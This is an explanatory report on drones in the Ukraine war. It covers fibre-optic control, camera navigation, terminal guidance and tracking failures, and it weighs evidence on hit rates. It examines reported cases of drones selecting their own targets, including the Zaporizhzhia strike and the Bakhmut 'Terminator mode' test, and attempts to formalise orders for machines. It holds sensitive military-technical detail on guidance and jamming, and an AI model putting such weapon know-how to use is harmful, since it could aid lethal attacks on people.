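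Jamming can't block the signal in a cable, so the pilot can watch the target until impact and cancel the strike by steering away at the last second. The drone also saves the energy a radio transmitter would use, and it can land beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle to pass.

The cable has costs of its own:

- Range: the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches. Shutyi gives ranges of 5 to 30 km for the Russian models of 2025.
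- Weight: the reel takes up lifting capacity, and Euromaidan Press notes that radio drones with terminal guidance can carry heavier payloads.
- Movement: the drone cannot easily circle a target or fly back over its own route without tangling the cable, and losing the cable means losing control.
- Supply: in mid-2025 a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a comparable radio model, and Ukraine could not get enough of them.

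Several pilots Jajcay spoke to resisted using fibre-optic drones for these reasons. The price matters less than it seems, though. Jajcay estimates that a radio drone flight costs about $500 in materials, or about $1,160 per hit at the team's 43% hit rate. If a fibre-optic flight costs $1,000, it has to hit 86% of the time to match that. But the 43% is an average over flights with and without jamming. Against a target with a working jammer, a radio drone's hit rate may be close to zero, and then almost any fibre-optic drone is cheaper per hit.

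In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, calls fibre-optic control "far more effective" than AI targeting. Its success is the main reason to doubt that jamming forces an army to hand decisions to machines, because a pilot can control the drone despite jamming as far as the cable reaches. The case for onboard guidance is stronger when the target is too far away, the route has too many obstacles, or the army has too few cables or skilled pilots.

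Human control does not guarantee restraint. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, points out that FPV pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit. Yet Russian pilots have attacked people who were clearly civilians so often that the practice is known as a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks were war crimes and crimes against humanity.

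### Finding the way by camera

A drone attacking a refinery 1,000 km inside Russia is too far away to be controlled by cable, and it often loses satellite navigation on the way. CSIS describes a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border. Some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate across it by comparing sensor readings with satellite images and terrain data loaded before launch.

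Navigation of this kind combines two methods. In visual odometry, software measures how far the ground has shifted between one camera image and the next and adds up the movements. Small errors also accumulate, so a drone that misjudges distance by 1% would be 600 metres off after crossing the 60 km belt. Map matching can correct this by searching the stored images for the place that best fits the current view, such as a bend in a river or a road junction, and updating the drone's estimated position. The software has little to match when the ground is covered in snow, cloud is thick or the map is out of date.

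Height can also limit visual navigation. Skydio's drones could at first navigate this way only below 30 metres, because their cameras saw too few distinct features from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres.

This technology replaces satellite positioning, but people still choose the target, such as a refinery, and plan the flight, usually as a chain of more than 1,000 waypoints around Russian air defences. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, receives a 15-to-20-page plan that describes the target and sets out the mission minute by minute. The Lyutyi can fly parts of its route alone, but a person mostly steers the final approach, even to targets more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operator stays in contact with the drone.

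Map matching also lets a weapon check that it is still inside its engagement area when an enemy is jamming satellite signals. This works only if the position errors are small compared with the distance from the area's boundary to the nearest place the weapon must not hit.

### A strike with terminal guidance

A human operator controls the Lyutyi drone at the end of its flight. For drones used at the front line, where jammers are beside the targets, developers instead automated the end of the flight.

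CSIS describes a strike with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system for FPV drones. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN code so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting. The pilot then flies toward the target area by video, with an enlarged view in one corner of the screen and a reading of how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the interference gets too strong, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction, without pursuing a target, until the drone has passed through the interference.

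Once back in contact, the pilot searches for and recognises a target, then marks it on the screen, and software takes over the steering. In a similar product from the company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target from image to image while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. In the intercepted footage that Euromaidan Press described, the drone waited for the pilot to confirm a target, and about six seconds later its display changed from "Aim" to "Attacking".

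The drone then enters the jammed area. Portable Russian jammers typically protected a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. At 100 km/h, a drone crosses 300 metres in 11 seconds. The pilot may be unable to send it commands throughout that time, but the drone no longer needs them to hit its target.

| Decision | Before the mark | After the mark, link working | After the link drops |
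|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Pilot | Software, with small corrections from the pilot | Software |
| What the object is | Pilot | The pilot can look again | Nobody checks |
| Whether to attack | Pilot, or a commander | Already settled | Already settled |
| Whether to stop | Pilot, or a commander | The pilot, if the system accepts an override | Nobody |

People still decide where to search, what the object is and whether to attack it. Once the pilot marks a target, the software does most of the steering. If soldiers beside a marked vehicle raise their hands in surrender eight seconds before impact, the software keeps following the vehicle. The pilot can cancel the strike only while the link lasts, and since it may fail at any moment, a pilot attacking a jammed target has to treat marking it as the final decision.

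The pilot also has to judge the target from farther away than in an ordinary FPV attack, because the pilot must mark it before jamming begins. Cheap cameras make this difficult. If a camera spreads 700 pixels evenly across a 120-degree view, a truck five metres long covers about 17 of them from 100 metres away, but only about three from 500 metres. Enlarging the image does not add detail the camera didn't record.

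A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. If jamming starts 300 metres from the target, the pilot has at most 200 metres to identify and mark it, or about seven seconds at 100 km/h. CSIS reports much longer recognition ranges, averaging 1 km in combat, so that distance varies greatly with the camera and the conditions. If jamming starts before the pilot can recognise a target, the pilot has to mark something unidentified or give up the attack.

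### When tracking slips

A simple tracker matches patches of an image without identifying the objects in them. It stores the small patch around the pilot's mark, finds the most similar patch near the same place in the next image, and moves the mark there. As the drone approaches, the target looks larger and its angle changes, so the software has to keep updating its stored patch. If the target passes behind a tree, the best match may be the tree. If the software then updates its patch with the image of the tree, it will track the tree, and the method has no step for finding the original target again.

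Something like this may have happened to the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that gained a lock-on function in 2023. Footage from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. In February an analyst suggested that Russia had switched the function off, according to Breaking Defense. The evidence came from operators' screens, on which a box had previously followed the target, but video alone cannot show whether such a box guided the drone or only helped its operator. By March 2025 the problems seemed to be over, and Lancets used lock-on in about a third of their attacks.

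Ukrainian units had similar trouble. "Michael", who commanded a National Guard drone unit called Typhoon, tested a lock-on system a couple of times with inconclusive results. It could hold a target only if the target stood out clearly from its background, which was especially difficult in summer. Heorhii Volkov, another drone commander, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found it most useful once a target was already burning and easy to see, and in one operation near Kharkiv his team switched it on only after the first hit.

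With a working link, the pilot can see that the tracking box has jumped to the wrong object and correct it. Terminal guidance is built for strikes in which jamming cuts the link, so the pilot can't make that correction. In the Lancet's case the tracker jumped to debris, but it would have followed a civilian car just as readily.

### The evidence for better hit rates

CSIS says that autonomous navigation, including this final guidance, raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures come from interviews in which several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies said they were right. Some of those companies sell guidance systems. A strike counted as successful if the drone hit within a "reasonable radius", even if it missed the part of a tank it had to hit to destroy it.

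The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting hit rate. CSIS calls it a three- to fourfold gain, but going from 15% to 75% would be fivefold. For the units Makarchuk described, which already hit 30–50% of the time, a rise to 75% would multiply the rate by 1.5 to 2.5. In July 2024, Makarchuk predicted a rate of about 80%, and by March 2025 developers claimed the same rate. Michael answered that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could reach 80% by hand.

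It is also unclear which flights belong in the calculation. The software can help only after a drone reaches a place where the pilot can mark a target. If a quarter of drones never get that far and 80% of the others hit, the success rate is 80% per marked target but 60% per launch.

NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, had sold more than 15,000 copies of its drone targeting software by November 2024 and delivered over 10,000. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* that the company could not always confirm strikes visually because of heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and "a lot" of strikes on supply targets.

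Missing video can distort a hit rate badly. Suppose a unit makes 100 attacks, sees the end of 60 of them and counts 45 hits. It could honestly report a hit rate of 75%. But the 40 attacks it didn't see might all have missed or all have hit, so the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The unseen attacks are also likely to be the most heavily jammed, where terminal guidance matters most. Another drone watching from a distance can show how some of them ended.

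The Institute for the Study of War was much more sceptical in June 2025, judging that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale and that both had turned to fibre-optic drones instead. A manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on small drones at the front. Those drones had trouble following moving targets, and pilots struggled to get them close enough to use the guidance, partly because Russia had placed jammers all along the front as well as beside its equipment. The guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

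This assessment also rests on interviews and footage rather than a count of flights. But some of the people interviewed make drones, and they had little commercial reason to invent the weaknesses they admitted. CSIS largely agrees with the assessment on scale. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built. The 70–80% figure is therefore best treated as what a well-configured system might achieve against a clear target once the pilot has managed to lock on.

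Badly configured systems were common. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software company Twist Robotics, says that Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones in large numbers in March 2024, but that interest had collapsed by June. He says another company had sold cheap kits without training, and soldiers concluded that guidance didn't work. He was talking about a competitor, but poor results would have put off good pilots quickly. Makarchuk estimated that a simple targeting system added $150 to the cost of a drone. At Jajcay's figure of $500 a flight, a team that already hit 43% of the time would need to reach 56% to get the same number of hits for its money, while a beginner hitting 15% would need only about 20%.

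### After 2024

Terminal guidance spread anyway. Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. A pilot with the call sign Mex had used one to hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away, and said the strike would have been impossible without it. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, summarising The New York Times, describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which can complete its attack through heavy jamming after losing contact with its pilot. These accounts show that more units came to rely on the technology, but they give no hit rate to compare with the older figures. Those figures also predate Ukraine's official tests of 2026.

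Ukraine says that a person must make every decision to strike. But the newer software can recognise objects as well as follow a patch of image, and in Mex's system these included cars and motorcycles. If Mex placed a mark roughly when a car was still two or three kilometres away, the software would move the mark onto the car. That helps a pilot with a poor picture. If two cars are close to the mark, though, the software may determine which one the drone hits, and the pilot may lose the link before being able to tell them apart on the screen.

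## Drones that choose a target after contact is lost, 2024 to 2026

With terminal guidance, a pilot marks a target, at least roughly, before the link fails. In 2026, officials, reporters and drone makers described drones that attacked without a pilot marking a target. People gave these drones an area to search, and software picked the object to hit. One of them killed three civilians in a Ukrainian city. A group of ten may have killed Russian soldiers in 2024, and another drone picked its own target on a Swedish test range.

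Jamming did not cut the link in any of these cases. The drone in the city had no radio for an operator to use. Whoever ran the 2024 test deliberately left the drones without a link, and the Swedish crew reportedly kept theirs throughout. The designers may have been preparing for communications denial, or they may have had another reason to do without a pilot.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall nearby and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which draws on information from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the debris.

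The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. Other Molniyas have a control link. The ones investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia had a camera and a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, but no antenna for communicating with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report.

By the Ukrainian account, the attack was supposed to go like this:

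1. Before launch, operators chose a particular gas station and loaded images of the terrain.
2. In flight, software compared the camera's view with those images to keep the drone on course.
3. Near the station, the software looked for types of object it had learned to recognise and picked one, most likely a propane tank.
4. The drone dived at that object.

The drone never completed the last step, because it failed to get round a building beside the station, The Insider reported.

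| Decision | Who made it, by the Ukrainian account |
|---|---|
| Where to fly | People, before launch; software kept the drone on course |
| Where to search | People, who chose the gas station |
| What an object is | Software, using types that people had trained it to recognise |
| Whether to attack it | Software, once an object matched one of those types |
| Whether to stop | Nobody |

The people who launched the drone had already decided to attack a gas station in a city, so the software selected only which part of it to hit. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. They did not know why Russia had picked those targets for its tests.

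Bubynets was running away when the drone came down, and nobody could call off the strike. A pilot watching live video might have seen her and could have turned the drone away, but might have chosen not to. Russian pilots elsewhere in Ukraine have chased and killed people they could see were civilians.

Some experts think weapons like this could be safer than older ones, because a drone with a camera can check what it is about to hit and an artillery shell can't. They argue that future weapons should therefore have to carry AI. Opponents, including the Red Cross, reply that software may fail to tell civilians from combatants. The safety argument also depends on someone loading instructions about when not to attack. Software that can recognise a propane tank could probably be trained to recognise a person and turn away, but the Ukrainian officials described only objects that the drone had been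 trained to attack.

### What the wreckage can show

The evidence suggests that nobody was piloting the drone remotely. The missing antenna means nobody could have sent it commands by radio. Meduza also reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything. The lack of transmissions would be weaker evidence on its own, because a drone can receive commands without sending video back.

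Many long-range drones fly to preset coordinates without a pilot, so the absence of a pilot does not show that software chose the target. To establish that it did, investigators need evidence of what the drone's computer was doing.

The computer was a Jetson Orin, a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition software. The Times photographed one in each of two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed the identification. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is good evidence of what the drone could do, but it can also serve other purposes. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The terrain images aren't conclusive either, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates can use such images when an enemy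 jams satellite navigation.

The best evidence is the software. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could read its code and see which types of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. If they read it correctly, the module did more than navigate. But Nvidia checked only the hardware, and the description of the code comes from one side in the war.

It is also less certain which drone the evidence came from. Kramer writes that investigators found the Nvidia computers in debris from this attack and from others in the city, while The Insider mentions only the wreckage of other drones. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times report. The connection between that drone and the intact ones is plausible, but the evidence for it is therefore largely the investigators' word. Ukraine says Russia had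 been testing such drones over the city since May, and Ukrainian investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July.

The claim that the drone targeted a propane tank is also an inference, which is why Kramer writes "most likely". The software may have picked a tank on the far side of the building and steered the drone straight toward it, into the wall. Or the drone may have hit the wall while still following its route, before the software had picked a target. Both would leave the same debris. A recording of what the software had detected could show which happened, but the officials described only stored images and code.

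There is fairly strong evidence that Russia was testing drones that pick their own object to hit at a chosen site, but much weaker evidence that the software's choice killed these three people. They died because the drone flew into a wall, which a drone flying to fixed coordinates could also have done.

Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), a short Semafor report, makes the broader claim that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's wording is safer because soldiers may have died in earlier attacks that nobody documented.

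Another Russian drone, the V2U, was already reputed to choose its own targets. But CSIS doubted that anybody had yet automated an entire mission, and *Ukranian Drones*, an article on AI weapons in the war, found no publicly known drone that automated every step of a combat mission. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, had examined downed Russian drones and concluded that Russia was adopting AI-enhanced weapons, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database. The Zaporizhzhia case is easier to assess than these general claims because it has a date, a place, named victims and hardware that reporters saw.

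### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that Ukraine had already used such drones against soldiers in a test. He was speaking at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted in London. The test apparently took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

Ten quadcopters flew a preset course toward the front line and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises their instructions as destroying everything they encountered. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that the drones had no connection and sent no video. People later checked the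 area with piloted drones and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The story depends on Kokhanovskyy, who said that he had first-hand knowledge of the test but that his present company had no part in it, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because officially a person must decide whether to strike. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

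Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to loosen its rules and has a commercial interest in the subject, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step. Still, this would be an odd story to invent at an event hosted by his country's embassy, because it describes Ukrainian forces breaking Ukrainian rules.

Even if the flight happened as he described it, the claim that the quadcopters killed the soldiers is an inference. A camera drone that arrives afterwards can show bodies and a wrecked truck, but usually not what killed the soldiers or when. On a contested front, artillery, mines or piloted drones could have left the same scene. Investigators would need video from before the attack, or fragments of the quadcopters beside the bodies.

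If the two soldiers and the truck were each hit by one drone, three of the ten drones hit something, which is at the bottom of the 30–50% range that Makarchuk gave for most units' piloted drones at about the same time. Ten drones are too few to support the conclusion of an academic quoted by Tom's Hardware that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better. Some drones may also have hit things that the later flights did not spot. InternetUA says nobody knows how the quadcopters compared with pilots. But the test was a one-off, which would make sense if its results had disappointed the people who ran it.

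Under an order to attack whatever is in an area, the choice of targets depends almost entirely on the area's boundary and the time of the attack. Such an order is broader than "weapons free", the loosest setting for air defence crews, which still forbids firing at aircraft the crew has identified as friendly. Before launching the quadcopters, somebody would have had to know that no Ukrainian soldiers, civilians or prisoners were inside the boundary, and that none would enter it. The drones also needed accurate positioning, because an error of a few hundred metres could have caused a quadcopter to switch to this mode above Ukrainian trenches. The software would still have treated a Russian soldier who raised his hands as a target.

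Small Wars Journal writes that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That overlooks the UN Panel's 2021 passage on the Kargu-2 in Libya, which many readers took as a report of such use. Neither case has enough evidence to be established as the first. The same article explains that such cases are hard to prove because a weapon without a data link may leave no operator's log and no video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had so much to examine because some of the Russian drones failed to explode.

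Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, later told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. His statement confirms that Ukraine has tested the same kind of weapon as in the Bakhmut case, but it does not confirm what happened there.

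### Ukraine's trial of automatic guidance

The weapons Ukraine is buying in large numbers are less independent. In 2026 its defence ministry and Brave1 tested automatic guidance from seven companies on multirotor drones that could carry at least 2 kg, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

Each drone had to fly 2 km, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock on to it from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle by itself. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

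A typical portable jammer reaches less than 500 metres, so a drone that locks on from that distance can do so before the jamming starts. The new systems also recognised targets from that far away and followed moving ones, both of which small drones had reportedly struggled to do in 2025. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and a vehicle driving at 50 km/h moves 250 metres in that time.

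Two hits in three attempts is a fairly easy standard, though. If a system hits with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

A system that misses half the time therefore passes half the time. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. If all seven systems had a true hit rate of 50%, the chance of six or more passing would be only about 6%. At a 70% hit rate, it would be about 33%. The trial is good evidence that the technology works under these conditions, but it can't show whether a particular company's system hits 60% or 95% of the time.

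The test also measured whether a drone could hit a target, not whether it could tell lawful targets from others. The ministry describes one target vehicle, with no buses, ambulances or Ukrainian vehicles nearby for the drone to avoid. Software that chased any large moving object would have passed as easily as software that could recognise an armoured vehicle. With only one vehicle to attack, it made little difference whether the pilot or the software picked it. A test of recognition would mix military vehicles with many others and count mistaken attacks as well as hits on the intended targets.

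The omission is reasonable if a person always decides on the strike, as the ministry says. But passing this trial doesn't show that a system is fit to search alone, and an army could be tempted to use it that way if a software update later added the ability. The ministry's description doesn't mention jamming either, although jamming is the main reason to buy the equipment.

The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, and that Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets. It gave no starting number and no count of failed strikes, so the tenfold figure doesn't show how many strikes succeeded or whether the hit rate improved. The rate would have fallen if launches of these drones had increased more than tenfold.

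The ministry calls this the first large-scale trial of automatic guidance to use one scenario and clear criteria. Units were evidently using such systems before they had a common test to compare them.

### A Swedish drone that ranked its targets

In the Swedish test, the drone did more of the target selection itself. The test took place in January at a range in Karlskoga, during an event run by the arms company BAE Systems Bofors, and used software from the Swedish company Scaleout. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported it in September. "NATO-backed" means that NATO's innovation programme, DIANA, selected Scaleout as one of its innovators for 2025 (Defence Blog, *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*), not that NATO ran the test or adopted the drone.

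*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), Scaleout's own account, describes a drone that searched snow-covered ground at −18°C for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. Its software estimated each object's location and gave the object a score. The drone pursued the highest-scoring object without human control, and could switch if something more important appeared.

People had set the scoring criteria beforehand. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that they gave a missile launcher 10 points and a radar 6, and that the software multiplies the points by its confidence that it has identified the target correctly. A radar at 90% confidence scores 5.4 and a launcher at 50% scores 5, so the drone attacks the radar. If a clearer view raises confidence in the launcher to 60%, its score rises to 6 and the drone switches to it. By choosing the points, people decided in advance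 how much uncertainty to accept for a more valuable target, whether or not they realized it.

A ranked list of possible targets always has something at the top, even when none of them is the intended target. If the launcher has left and the area contains only a timber lorry that looks slightly like it, the lorry may rank first. The people setting the criteria therefore also need to set a minimum score that a target must reach before the drone can attack it.

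When the drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the target's last observed position and looked again. This helps if a vehicle drives behind some trees. But the stored position goes out of date, as did the ship reports that Tomahawk crews used in the 1980s, and the drone may find a different vehicle of the same type there. Mistaking one vehicle for another would do little harm on a range with a few known vehicles.

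Scaleout describes the search and pursuit but not an explosion. Its web page *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* confirms the event and says that onboard software selected targets according to the mission's requirements. The claim of a hit comes from press coverage. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which draws on Amir's article, the drone picked out an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable object and dropped an explosive on it. BAE's press release did not mention a hit. Scaleout calls the aircraft an Airolit S1, but the press calls it BAE's ALMA, and Scaleout's list of targets does not include an engineering vehicle. The accounts may describe different flights at the same event.

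InternetUA adds that people defined the mission, started it and kept a pilot on standby, with a working connection throughout. Amir's headline mentions a map drawn by people. The test therefore showed that a small onboard computer can find and rank vehicles within limits that people set, but not what the drone would do if jammed, because the pilot could have stepped in at any time.

### Eight drones and one approval in Wales

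In a British trial on 28 April 2026, Applied Intuition UK flew eight drones together in a simulated mission, with pilots standing by (Janes, 2026). In a real operation, AI would control the group, but people would decide on any use of lethal force.

RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), drawing on The Telegraph, describes a test of eight quadcopters in Wales. The drones took off by themselves. Two flew ahead to scout, and the others followed targets that stood in for a column of armoured vehicles. After a human operator gave permission, the drones carried out a simulated bombing. The company that developed the system had built it in four months with Ukrainian help and was waiting for the British defence ministry to decide on further funding.

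In this arrangement, the machines fly, search and do part of the identification, and a person decides only whether to attack. Steering a drone requires continuous video and control, but approving an attack requires only a usable picture and a way to send a yes or no. A link that works for a few seconds every minute might be enough for that.

But if the approval cannot get through at all, the British drones must either give up the attack or carry it out without permission. The published descriptions of the trial don't cover that case. The hardware would look the same either way, and an army could switch between the two behaviors by changing a setting.

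The operator's attention is limited too. *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Prus, 2026) reports that one operator in Florida commanded three drones that destroyed three targets with live warheads in January 2026. An operator who has one minute to approve three attacks can spend 20 seconds on each. With 30 attacks, the operator has two seconds for each and is approving whatever the software suggests.

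### Jamming and the other reasons for autonomy

Jamming gives armies a reason to automate the last part of an attack, but terminal guidance already does this after a pilot has picked the target. Armies face several other pressures to automate, most of which still allow a person to choose the target.

| Motive | What it gives the machine | How a person could still choose the target |
|---|---|---|
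| Jamming near the target | Final steering | Mark the target before the link drops, or use fibre-optic cable |
| Danger to pilots | Flying without a radio link | Choose a fixed target before launch |
| Too few skilled pilots | Flying and steering | Mark a target and let software do the rest |
| Large numbers of drones | Flying, searching and dividing up targets | Approve each attack |
| Long range | Navigation | Choose a fixed target before launch |
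| Speed | Firing in time | Supervise, and stop the weapon if there is time |

Kramer points out that drone pilots have become prime targets. A drone that transmits nothing gives the enemy no signal to trace, and nobody has to stay within radio range after launch. This would be a good reason to leave out the antenna even without jamming.

Skilled pilots are also scarce. Beginners hit far less often, so software that takes over the steering helps them most, even if it doesn't pick the target.

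Using many drones at once also makes it harder for people to make each decision to attack, because an army that wants to send hundreds cannot give each its own crew, however good its radios are. At three to six people per drone, flying eight at once would take 24 to 48 people. The British system is meant to need one person to approve the attack, though others would still have to launch and maintain the drones.

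A link to a distant drone is often hard to keep, even without enemy jamming, because the drone drops below the horizon when it descends. A drone sent to strike a refinery or a bridge only needs better navigation to cope with this, because people can choose the target the day before. But a truck may have moved by the time the drone arrives, and then a person or the drone's software has to look for it.

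Speed is the strongest reason for machine authority in air defence, where an interceptor may have seconds to hit an incoming drone and a person who must approve each shot can be too slow. The target is also usually another machine, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone than in an attack on the ground. Kokhanovskyy's planned battery still needs a person at the last step. Staff who plan attacks on the ground also want to work faster, and Small Wars Journal mentions AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. It says that under current American practice, software may help detect, identify and prioritise targets while a person decides whether to attack.

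A drone has to choose its own target only when people can neither identify the target before launch nor reach the drone afterwards. The soldiers and the truck near Bakhmut met both conditions, although the testers had cut the link themselves. The gas station in Zaporizhzhia did not, because it stays in one place and the drone's operators could have chosen a particular tank there in advance.

Russia has not explained its tests, but its engineers may have let the drone choose what to hit mainly to make it more accurate. A drone that navigates by camera, or by jammed satellite signals, might arrive 20 metres off and hit the forecourt instead of the tank. Recognition software that can find the tank corrects that error. Kramer says that such a drone can be more accurate than one that flies to coordinates.

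*Ukranian Drones* reports that drones under full human control are still far more common in Ukraine than semi-autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds. Jammers line the whole front, but both armies have mostly kept their pilots in contact by changing frequencies, adding relays or unreeling cable, which suggests that jamming alone does not force armies to let machines choose targets. But even before he became defence minister, while he was first deputy prime minister, Fedorov said that Ukraine was trying to stimulate "every stage of autonomy" and needed to buy more autonomous drones.

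## Attempts to write a commander's intent for machines, 2007 to 2026

Whoever launches a drone that picks its own target must decide before launch what it may attack, because nobody can explain the order to it later. People who lose contact with their commander can work from a statement of the commander's purpose. Researchers have spent almost twenty years trying to write something similar for machines, first for simulators and headquarters computers and later for vehicles and weapons that an enemy might cut off from their commanders.

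### Languages for orders

Headquarters write orders in ordinary prose, so a computer simulation of a battle cannot carry them out until somebody translates them. A battle management language replaces the prose with fixed terms and a fixed grammar, so that an order can have only one meaning. By 2009 the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, which sets standards for connecting simulators, was developing one for coalitions of armies. Researchers later used such a language to command groups of robots.

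Military orders traditionally state who does what, where, when and why. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) argued in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* that these five categories are not exact enough for a machine. If an order to fire gives an artillery battery a location, that might be where the battery should stand or where the shells should land. An officer can tell which from the context, but a computer needs a separate entry for each.

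How much detail an order needs depends on who receives it. An officer ordered to take a bridge can work out the steps, but a robot that cannot plan needs a list of actions it can carry out directly. A machine's orders also need separate entries for prohibitions. A soldier told "do not cross phase line alpha" (a line on the map that units use to coordinate their movements) keeps it in mind while doing everything else. For a machine, Tolk and colleagues would write it as a "negative task" alongside the other tasks.

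One proposal would turn the rules of engagement into a decision matrix, a table that gives the next task for each combination of current task and event. For example, if a gun crew is answering one call for fire and receives another, the next task is to check which call has priority. With 10 tasks and 20 kinds of event, somebody has to fill in 200 boxes, and the table still doesn't cover any other kind of event.

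Times and places are the easiest to handle, because a computer can check whether one event ends before another starts or whether two areas overlap. The state of a battle is much harder to assess. A commander may order an attack once supplies are sufficient, and a machine could test this by checking whether there is enough fuel and ammunition. But how much fuel is enough depends on the terrain and the weather, and how much ammunition is enough depends on the enemy and the soldiers' training.

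The purpose of an order, the "why", was harder still to represent. Hieb and Schade (2007), who worked on these languages, wrote that no well-established method existed for modelling a commander's intent. Orders had to be exact enough for a computer to process but expressive enough to convey the commander's goals. Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues (2009), in *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism*, proposed adding intent and desired effects to the standards. But an entry for the purpose only stores it, and software that cannot reason about "so that the brigade can attack at 06:00" will carry out the same tasks with or without those words.

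### What a machine can check

Several parts of an order do translate well, because a weapon can compare them with a number or a list.

| Part of the order | What the weapon checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Its position against a boundary | An enemy jams or falsifies the position |
| Time limit | A clock | The reason for the attack disappears earlier |
| Type of target | A recognition score against a minimum | Something harmless looks similar |
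| Number of attacks | A counter | Several weapons each keep their own count |
| No-strike places | Distance from listed points | A field hospital opens after launch |
| Conditions for stopping | Measurable signs, such as low fuel | The danger has no sign on the list |

Proportionality is hard to turn into a condition that a machine can check. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose three civilians are standing beside an enemy truck. A commander might judge an attack lawful if the truck carries the enemy's only bridging equipment and unlawful if it is empty, but the camera shows the same picture in both cases. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Kate Devitt points out that the law leaves this assessment to the individual commander. An order can replace that assessment with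 a fixed limit, such as no attack if the camera shows any civilian. A machine can check such a limit more easily, but the limit doesn't account for the truck's military value.

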